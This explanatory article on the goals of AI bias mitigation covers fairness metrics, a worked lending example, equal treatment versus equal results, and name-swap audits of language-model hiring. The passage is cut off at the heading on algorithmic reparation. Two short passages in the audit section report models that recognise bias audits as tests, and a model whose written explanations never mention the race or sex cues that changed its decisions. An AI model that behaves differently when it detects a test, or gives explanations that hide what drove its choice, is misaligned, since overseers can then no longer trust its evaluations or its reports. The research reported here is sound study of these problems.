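# The Goals of Bias and Harm Mitigation in AI Systems

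## What bias mitigation is and how its goals are stated

Bias mitigation is the attempt to reduce an AI system's unfair or harmful effects on people by changing the system, the data behind it or the way an organisation uses it. Most of the research concerns systems that help make decisions about individuals. A model (a program that has learned statistical patterns from past cases) estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, a defendant to be rearrested or a patient to need extra care, and a bank, court or hospital acts on the estimate. The same issues now arise in systems that transcribe speech, label photographs and write text.

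Researchers in educational and employment testing proposed fairness criteria much like today's in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Computer scientists took up the subject later. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) gathered 341 publications on mitigation methods and found fewer than ten for each year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 for 2017 and 46 for 2018. The increase followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called the score biased against Black defendants in 2016, and its makers replied with a different measure of fairness, according to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018).

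In their survey, Hort and colleagues treat fairness as the absence of bias. This definition is workable but leaves the goal of mitigation largely undefined, because people who agree that a system is biased often disagree about what an unbiased one would do. Some want the same rule applied to everyone, regardless of group. Others want equal results across groups, equal accuracy, or safeguards that each person can invoke. For systems that generate text and images, the aim is often respectful and truthful content.

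### How an AI system comes to treat people badly

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that "biased data", the usual explanation for bias in AI systems, is too broad a phrase to guide a repair. They give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and adding photographs of women improves it. In the second, a model that rates job candidates seldom recommends women, and adding data on women changes nothing. The smile detector had been trained on too few women, whereas the hiring model had learned from human assessors' ratings, and the added ratings reflected the same prejudice.

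Data can be skewed because the sample does not match the people who will encounter the system. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from countries such as Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Accurate data can also cause problems. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the sample and the world, from societal bias, where the data accurately reflect a world that is objectionable. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned one woman in twenty would have matched that fact, but Google changed its results to show more women, a decision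 that better sampling could not have settled.

A badly chosen prediction target does harm even when the sample is good. American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that one widely used product predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's illness. Because of unequal access to care, less was spent on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that these figures come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, though Obermeyer and colleagues describe the product as typical of its industry.

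Researchers disagree about whether ordinary testing would have caught the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, are more confident in such checks, because comparing the scores with patients' actual health exposed the problem. The result depends largely on what the tester compares the scores with, and the software looks excellent when they are compared with cost.

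Even a design choice that looks like bookkeeping can cause harm. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up a claimant's wages over one-month periods, starting from the date of the claim. A claimant whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. Human Rights Watch reported the fault, and Jacobs and Wallach describe it as a failure of measurement. The recorded wages were correct, but the period the designers chose did not fit the way people are paid.

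Harm can also begin after a sound model is released. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes tools used in contexts they were not designed for, often because an organisation lets a tool meant to assist a person act alone. The problem is subtler in criminal justice, where a judge remains in charge but may interpret a risk score in ways that its designers never modelled.

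The cause of a harm affects the legal remedy too. Edwin Eboigbe argues that American law treats several causes differently, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). A discriminatory rule written into the code falls under disparate treatment, the ban on treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A pattern the system learned from skewed data falls under disparate impact, which concerns neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. For a design choice that nobody tested, Eboigbe finds only an underdeveloped duty to investigate.

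### Allocative harm, representational harm and poor service

An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a person or group a resource or an opportunity. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a recent example from lending, in which Earnest Operations used AI models to assess applicants. In the settlement document, the Office alleges that the company failed to guard against disparate outcomes and that one variable in its software, the Cohort Default Rate, led to them. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disparate Impact Lives* that this variable is the average rate of loan default associated with a particular college, and that the alleged victims were Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. An applicant could thus score worse because earlier students of the same college had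 defaulted more often. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations.

A representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group in what a system says or shows. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for Black-identifying first names returned a higher percentage of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for white-identifying names. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, uses the case to illustrate demeaning treatment. The stereotype is harmful even if it never affects a lending decision, and Suresh and Guttag observe that such advertisements would also cause an allocative harm if they led to discrimination against loan applicants.

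Poor service, called "quality-of-service harm" in the literature, means that a system works worse for some groups than for others. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), Koenecke and colleagues compared five prominent speech-recognition systems. All had a lower average word error rate, roughly the proportion of words that the software gets wrong, for white American speakers than for speakers of African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. Some speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal", and one classification of the errors found that this contributed most often. A review, *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), reports the same disadvantage across several fields of research, and *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to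 ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) examines its sources. The harm includes the extra effort people must make to get the same use out of a system that works badly for them, as *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) notes.

These harms overlap, but they differ in when they occur and how easily they can be counted. A speaker gets poor service as soon as the software fails, while an unfair allocation may occur only when somebody later acts on the output, a difference that *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) analyzes. Much of the foundational work on fairness dealt with allocative harm, according to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), and the best-known formulas compare decisions about individuals. Representational harm is harder to count because it lies partly in what people come to believe about a group, which approval and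 refusal counts don't measure.

### Goal, metric and technique

A goal describes what should be true of the world, for example that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their race. A metric measures how far the world meets the goal, such as each racial group's approval rate among people who would repay. A technique is a way to change the metric, such as lowering the cut-off score for one group. Developers easily confuse the three, and announce that a technique has made a model fair when it has equalized one metric across groups.

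Jacobs and Wallach use the vocabulary of the social sciences to describe the gap between goal and metric. Fairness is a "construct", something that nobody can observe directly, like socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, so a metric can only stand in for it and rests on assumptions. People who share a goal may still disagree about the best way to measure it, and evidence can help them. But people may also propose rival formulas because their goals differ, and mistake their disagreement for one about measurement. Jacobs and Wallach contend that the famous disputes over fairness metrics are really about values, and that conducting them in mathematics makes them less accessible to the people the systems are most likely to affect.

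A decision process can also meet a fairness metric without achieving the goal behind it. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires the same proportion of applicants from two groups, but chooses diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits then perform worse, which gives their group a bad record. Mitchell and colleagues add the more basic caution that someone who rejects a model's purpose will not accept the model just because it meets a fairness metric.

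Researchers sort techniques by the stage at which they intervene.

Pre-processing methods change the data before training. An engineer can give some past cases more weight, transform the variables so that they carry less information about group membership, or change the recorded outcomes. Hort and colleagues describe Kamiran and Calders's "massaging" method, which ranks the past cases and relabels those closest to the line between acceptance and refusal. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) points out that pre-processing requires access to the training data but not necessarily to the model.

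In-processing adds a fairness requirement to the model's training, which can take the form of a penalty or a constraint. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) summarises another version, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the main model's output, and the main model is trained to make that prediction harder. Because the engineer pursues accuracy and fairness together, in-processing can preserve the most usefulness. It requires control of the training process, and a given method often suits only certain types of model.

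Post-processing methods adjust a trained model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting different cut-off scores for different groups. They work on any model, including one whose inner workings the user cannot see, and are often the only option for an organisation that did not train the model. The common objection is that they use group membership openly.

Hort and colleagues counted 123 publications on mitigating bias before training, 212 on mitigating it during training and 56 on mitigating it afterward, with some publications in more than one category. Engineers can generally use any of these approaches to pursue any of the main group metrics, so choosing a technique does not determine the goal. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* reports that the effectiveness of its reweighting method depends on the fairness objective, so success on one metric may not carry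 over to another. A technique that ignores the cause of a harm may also fail to address it. For example, if a hospital uses a score that predicts cost, adjusting the cut-offs does not change what the score predicts.

### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. The lender approves 64 people in group A, of whom 48 repay, and 32 in group B, of whom 24 repay.

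| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, does not repay | 16 | 8 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would not have repaid | 24 | 62 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

In the formulas below, D is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. G is the applicant's group, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

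| Rate | In words | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that would repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ G = g) | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate | share of the group that the lender approves | P(D = 1 ∣ G = g) | 64% | 32% |
| True positive rate | share of those who would repay that the lender approves | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = g) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | share of those who would not repay that the lender approves | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = g) | 16/40 = 40% | 8/70 = 11% |
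| Positive predictive value | share of those approved who repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = g) | 48/64 = 75% | 24/32 = 75% |

The main group metrics compare these rates, or the scores behind them, across groups.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ G = B). The lender doesn't meet this requirement, since an applicant from group A is twice as likely to get a loan as one from group B.

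**Equalized odds** requires both groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0. The lender fails this standard because, although it approves 80% of future repayers in each group, it approves 40% of the non-repayers in A and 11% of those in B. It meets a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

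**Predictive parity** requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group: P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = B). With a repayment rate of 75% among approved applicants in both groups, the lender meets this requirement.

**Calibration** concerns the score S that the lender computes before deciding. Applicants with the same score must have the same probability of repayment in every group: P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = B) for each score s that occurs in both. A stricter version also requires the probability to equal s. The counts above don't include the scores, but they are compatible with calibration. For example, the software could give a score of 75% to everyone the lender approves, 33% to the refused applicants in A and 9% to those in B. Each score would match the actual repayment rate (12 of 36 refused applicants in A, 6 of 68 in B), and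 a single cut-off of 50% for both groups would produce the lender's decisions.

The lender can defend itself with predictive parity, equal opportunity and perhaps calibration, while a critic can cite demographic parity and equalized odds, and both have calculated correctly. With base rates of 60% and 30%, no lender that grants any loans can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the metrics correspond to different points of view. Comparing people with the same eventual outcome is closer to the applicants' concerns, while comparing people who received the same decision suits the lender, who knows the decision but not yet the outcome.

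It is unclear which group the gap in false positive rates wrongs. If a loan is always a benefit, group B loses out, because its non-repayers get fewer loans. But default can damage a borrower's credit score, and on that view the lender does more harm in group A. "Positive" here means repayment, whereas many credit risk analysts call default the positive outcome. *Classification* names this reversal as a frequent source of confusion. Under the analysts' definition, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups.

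The example also assumes the lender knows things that real lenders don't. Eighteen of the refused applicants would have repaid, but a real bank would have no record of this. A lender can compute selection rates and the repayment rate of approved borrowers from its own files. To compute base rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, it has to guess whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In small groups, a few outcomes can also change the result. If two more of the 32 approved borrowers in group B had defaulted, their repayment rate would have been 69% and the lender would have failed predictive parity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed thresholds for such gaps raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

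## Equal treatment: deciding without regard to group

On one view, bias mitigation is complete when an AI system no longer treats anyone differently because of a protected trait. By this standard, the lender that approves 64% of group A and 32% of group B has wronged nobody if it applied the same rule to both, though the gap may be a reason to worry about wages or schooling.

The case for equal treatment starts with the individual loan applicant. She can pay her bills on time and save for a deposit, but she can't choose her race, and she isn't responsible for how other people of that race repaid their loans. In April 2025, President Trump wrote this principle into an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which states that people should be "treated as individuals, not components of a particular race or group".

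Supporters of equal treatment also object to correcting unequal outcomes by treating groups differently. Suppose the lender closes its gap by accepting lower scores from group B. Two applicants with the same score, just under the old cut-off, would get different decisions because of their race, and the one refused did nothing to cause the gap. If refusing a loan because of race is wrong, the lender has done that wrong to improve its statistics. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) applies this argument to the law, objecting that liability for unequal outcomes requires "race-oriented policies and practices".

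*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a long dispute among American lawyers over what makes discrimination wrong. Some object to classification, which is sorting people by race, while others object to subordination, which is keeping a disadvantaged group down. A lower cut-off for group B repeats the wrong with different victims if the wrong is classification, but it may be a remedy if the wrong is subordination.

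American constitutional law leans toward the first answer. Courts treat any government decision based explicitly on race as suspect and require the government to show a compelling reason for it. When Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote, some race-conscious college admissions could still pass this test, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ban on disparate treatment applies a similar principle to employers and lenders. A bank that deliberately uses postcodes to exclude Black borrowers also violates this ban, even if its rules don't mention race.

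### Three formal versions

**Blindness**, also called fairness through unawareness, means leaving protected traits out of the inputs. Let x be everything the lender knows about an applicant, and xᵤ what remains after deleting the protected traits. A decision rule d is blind if d(x) = d(x′) for any two applicants with xᵤ = x′ᵤ. Anyone with the list of inputs can check this without data on who repaid. But the condition requires equal decisions only for applicants whose files otherwise match, and it doesn't limit what else the files contain.

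**Individual fairness** extends the protection to people who are merely alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start with a metric, a number d(x, y) for every pair of people that is close to 0 when the two are similar for the task at hand and close to 1 when they are very different. They let the decision involve chance, so that the system M gives each person a probability of each outcome. The requirement is

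D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. In a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between their chances of approval. If two borrowers are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

The element of chance matters because an ordinary cut-off breaks the condition. With a cut-off of 650, a borrower who scores 649 has no chance of a loan and one who scores 650 is certain to get it, although the two are nearly identical. An individually fair lender would have to let the chance of approval rise gradually with the score. Giving everyone the same chance would also satisfy the condition, but it would be useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the lender choose the system that costs it least among those that satisfy the condition. They show that this is a linear program,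 a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

**Counterfactual fairness** compares a person with themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To work out what would have happened, they need a causal model, a set of equations stating how each observed fact about a person arises from other facts and from hidden background factors U, such as temperament. Let A be the protected trait, X the other observed facts and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the trait,

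P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a).

The arrow means the analyst sets the trait to that value. First she infers the person's likely background factors from the observed facts. Then she changes a to a′ in the equations. Finally, she recomputes everything that depends on the trait, holding the background factors fixed, and checks whether the prediction has changed.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but drive no more aggressively. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that group. Among drivers with a taste of 3, a member has an aggressiveness of 2 and a non-member has an aggressiveness of 3. An insurer that ignores race and sets premiums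 by taste for red charges both the same. The member's taste would have been 2 and their premium lower if they had belonged to another group, so the price is counterfactually unfair. To charge for aggressiveness alone, the insurer has to know each driver's race and subtract 1 from the taste of group members.

Blindness permits the price based on colour and forbids the corrected one, while counterfactual fairness does the reverse. Individual fairness could permit either, depending on whether the metric compares the drivers' cars or their aggressiveness, but it is the only one of the three that limits how much premiums may differ between two slightly different drivers. Only counterfactual fairness tries to correct for the effects of past discrimination. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, who then default on loans more often. Under counterfactual fairness, a lender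 would be acting unfairly by using even a perfect forecast of default, because the defaults are a result of group membership.

### Proxies

Deleting a trait such as race from a person's file rarely removes all the information about it. Until the 1960s, some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite these tests as proof that a rule can clearly discriminate without using race.

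Language models can find a proxy for ethnicity in a few sentences about someone's hobbies. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, produced 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions differed only in a passage of additional information, such as community work and interests, which in most versions suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Every version listed English as the only language. Language models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They always identified it when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model.

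Other information can reveal a person's sex in a similar way. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés written by language models, from which the researchers had removed identifying details and gendered wording. The word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a skilled worker, still distinguished the women's résumés from the men's in all three model families.

Deleting the proxies as well is difficult. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every variable that helps a prediction is correlated with some protected trait, so deleting them all would leave little to decide with. People also regard some strong correlates as legitimate, such as education in hiring. Deleting only the illegitimate ones requires a view about which differences between people should count, and blindness was appealing partly because it seemed to make such a view unnecessary.

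Defenders of blindness can better reply that a model able to guess someone's background may not use the guess. When Chen and Xiao had models score the résumés against job descriptions, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The test was easy to pass because most of the models shortlisted every candidate. Still, the result means that leakage alone is not evidence of discrimination, so an auditor has to look at the decisions.

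### When the trait carries information

A system that successfully ignores group membership can still do harm. COMPAS, the reoffending score at the centre of the 2016 dispute, does not take a defendant's sex into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Across the range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

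Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women. A judge who followed it would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend, which Corbett-Davies and Goel regard as discrimination against the women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. The state's supreme court upheld the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate, but did not rule on whether the practice violates equal protection.

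Race-blind medicine has a similar problem. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses survey data on 18,000 Americans to predict diabetes, and assumes that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.15%, which is below the threshold, but the actual rate among such patients is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimates 1.9%, which is above the threshold, but the actual rate is 1.3%. Under the race-blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be tested without an expected net benefit.

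Defenders of equal treatment can answer that a sex-specific score rates a man as a greater risk than a woman with an identical record, and may send him to jail, because of what other men have done. But every statistical score judges people by what others have done. A sex-blind score raises the woman's score because of the conduct of men, and a score that uses age raises a young defendant's score because of the conduct of other young people. Defenders can still object, more narrowly, that the history of race and sex makes their official use especially dangerous. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept a version of this objection for medicine, where leaving race out may help guard against the belief that biology determines the differences between races.

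This narrower objection is more persuasive in a courtroom than in a clinic. Diabetes screening is not scarce, so the race-blind model harms patients in both groups and benefits no one. A more accurate risk score, however, may help some defendants at the expense of others. The accuracy argument also depends on good records. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug offences. A reoffending score that used race would reflect this difference in policing along with any difference in behaviour, so the case for sex-specific scores doesn't automatically apply to race.

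### Who decides that two people are alike

Individual fairness permits the use of a protected trait if the similarity metric treats it as relevant, so whether that use counts as fair depends entirely on the metric. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what it means for two people to be similar, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the assumption that a metric is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. They envisage a regulator imposing the metric or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

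The moral disagreement then becomes a disagreement about which metric to use. Dwork and colleagues mention that some colleges add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. A college that adds 100 points treats a disadvantaged student who scored 1,200 as similar to other students who scored 1,300. An opponent of this policy would compare that student with others who scored 1,200. Each side can satisfy the condition with its own metric, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

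Defenders reply that organisations already use such metrics, for example when a bank ranks applicants by credit score, and that making them public would be an improvement. Others have studied how to obtain a metric, and Ilvento proposes using a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers designers who can learn the distances for only a sample of pairs. They cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker but still provable guarantee.

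Corbett-Davies and Goel would largely replace the metric with estimates of each person's risk, made as accurate as possible by using protected traits where they help. They would then usually apply one cut-off to everyone. This is the most practical approach available, but it works only if the model predicts the right outcome. The hospital software that predicted spending could have treated patients with similar expected costs identically and still failed the sicker Black patients.

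### Whether a model can change someone's race

Researchers cannot assign people a race the way they assign patients a drug or a placebo. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues doubt that anyone can say precisely what it would mean for a person's race to have been different. If a Black loan applicant grew up in a segregated neighbourhood, for example, it is unclear whether the white version of her would have had the same parents, street and school. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody must choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Different choices can lead to different verdicts on the same loan.

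Kusner and colleagues offer a partial answer. They would generally treat anything that causes a protected trait as protected too, so a mother's race would be protected along with her child's. They admit that the causal equations are a strong assumption, but think that knowledge of how the variables are related should inform the decision anyway. A bank responds to signs of race, such as a name, so another possible reply is to ask only whether the bank would have decided differently if the name had been different. That question has a clear meaning, and a researcher can test it by changing the name, but it leaves out most of the history that counterfactual fairness was meant to address.

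Even if the counterfactual makes sense, counterfactual fairness may produce something other than equal treatment. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies it also has equal selection rates across groups. Under counterfactual fairness, group A's selection rate would stay the same if all its members had belonged to group B. If the two groups also have the same mix of background factors, A's members would then have been selected at B's rate, so the two rates must be equal.

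*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The argument for it fails if the groups differ in their background factors, for instance because past refusals have discouraged all but the strongest applicants in one group. Where the argument holds, though, a lender who adopts a definition designed to protect individuals must also produce equal results across groups, which many advocates of equal treatment want to avoid.

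### Name-swap audits of language models

Employers now use large language models to screen job applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite the case as background to one of the largest audits so far. They used a method from labour economics in which researchers submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

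Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American job postings. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, and the model decided whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points. They based the audit on a field experiment with human employers, which had found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

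The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to align the models reversed the bias, and they consider a preference in either direction a failure of equal treatment. Their evidence for the reversal is weaker than it might appear from the number of pairs, because only one of the models dates from 2023.

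Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and 58.9% when the CVs also stated each candidate's sex. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for which sex. Blindness succeeded here, but the conditions were favourable because the names had been assigned at random, so nothing else in a CV could reveal the candidate's sex.

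The format of the question strongly affects such results. When the models Rozado tested rated CVs one at a time, the difference between men and women was negligible. In the side-by-side test, they picked whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, a stronger preference than their preference for women. Chen and Xiao found that forcing models to pick a winner produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups, which would look like severe discrimination. The disparity vanished once they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

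Newer models may be less biased, or they may be better at recognising tests for bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the names. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they had planned in advance showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But when they asked the models about the purpose of an obvious audit, the models identified it as a test of bias 89% of the time. They also disguised some of the hiring comparisons by varying the candidates' qualifications. These showed no clear bias either, which makes it less likely that the models avoided bias only because they recognised the test.

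A name is also a weak signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models differ sharply in how often they infer a user's race from different cues, so an audit may find no bias because the model didn't infer race from the name. Other audits find that the disadvantage depends on the combination of traits or on the decision. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. Part of the gap came from adjectives, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions words like "empathetic". When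 the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Together, the audits don't support a general claim that language models favour men or women, or one race over another. They do show that an employer can't infer equal treatment from a test that found no bias on a different task or with a different prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show this with the simplest form of mitigation, an instruction telling the model not to discriminate. In simple tests, the instruction nearly eliminated bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage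 points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or sex.

They then tried to make the model itself blind. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these over texts about, say, Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction u that represents race inside the model. During screening, they replaced each activation v with

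v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant thus ends up at the same neutral point on the race direction, while the rest of the activation stays as it was. They did the same for sex.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others. The edit also reduced bias based on college affiliation, a proxy for race, although they had not used colleges to find the race direction. Without the edit, the models favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse over those from Georgetown or Emory.

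This is the best available answer to the problem of proxies, because it targets what the model infers as well as what the applicant discloses. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model usually lacks, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only on Black and white, male and female candidates. It also shares a weakness with the sex-blind COMPAS score, because neutralising sex in a model that estimates medical or criminal risk could remove information that the people being assessed need the model to have. It does no harm when two résumés are identical.

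## Equal results: closing gaps between groups

People who want equal results judge a system by who ends up with the job, the loan or the medical care. If a lender approves twice as many people in group A as in group B without a good reason, they think it should close the gap, even if it applies the same rule to everyone and means well. Few of them object to every gap, since some have innocent explanations. The argument is mostly about what counts as a good reason and who has to prove it.

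### How neutral rules carry disadvantage forward

Suppose earlier lenders refused group B out of prejudice. Its members bought fewer homes, saved less and now have shorter credit records. A lender that judges everyone by savings and credit history applies the same rule to all, and that rule may predict repayment well. But it also puts today's applicants at a disadvantage because of what earlier lenders did. Each refusal leaves the applicant with less to pass on to their children, so the disadvantage can last for generations without anyone intending it. Equal treatment permits all of these later refusals, which supporters of equal results see as its main failing.

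The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements applied to everyone, but they excluded Black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, criticises much of what followed from *Griggs*. But it notes that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect.

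In its moderate form, the goal asks employers only to drop barriers that do them no good, which weakens the objection that they should not have to repair inequality they did not cause. Duke Power lost little by giving up a test that did not pick better workers. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban, would ask whether any screening device measures what the job requires. She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Without an explanation, an employer will struggle to show that the rejections were necessary.

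### Algorithmic reparation

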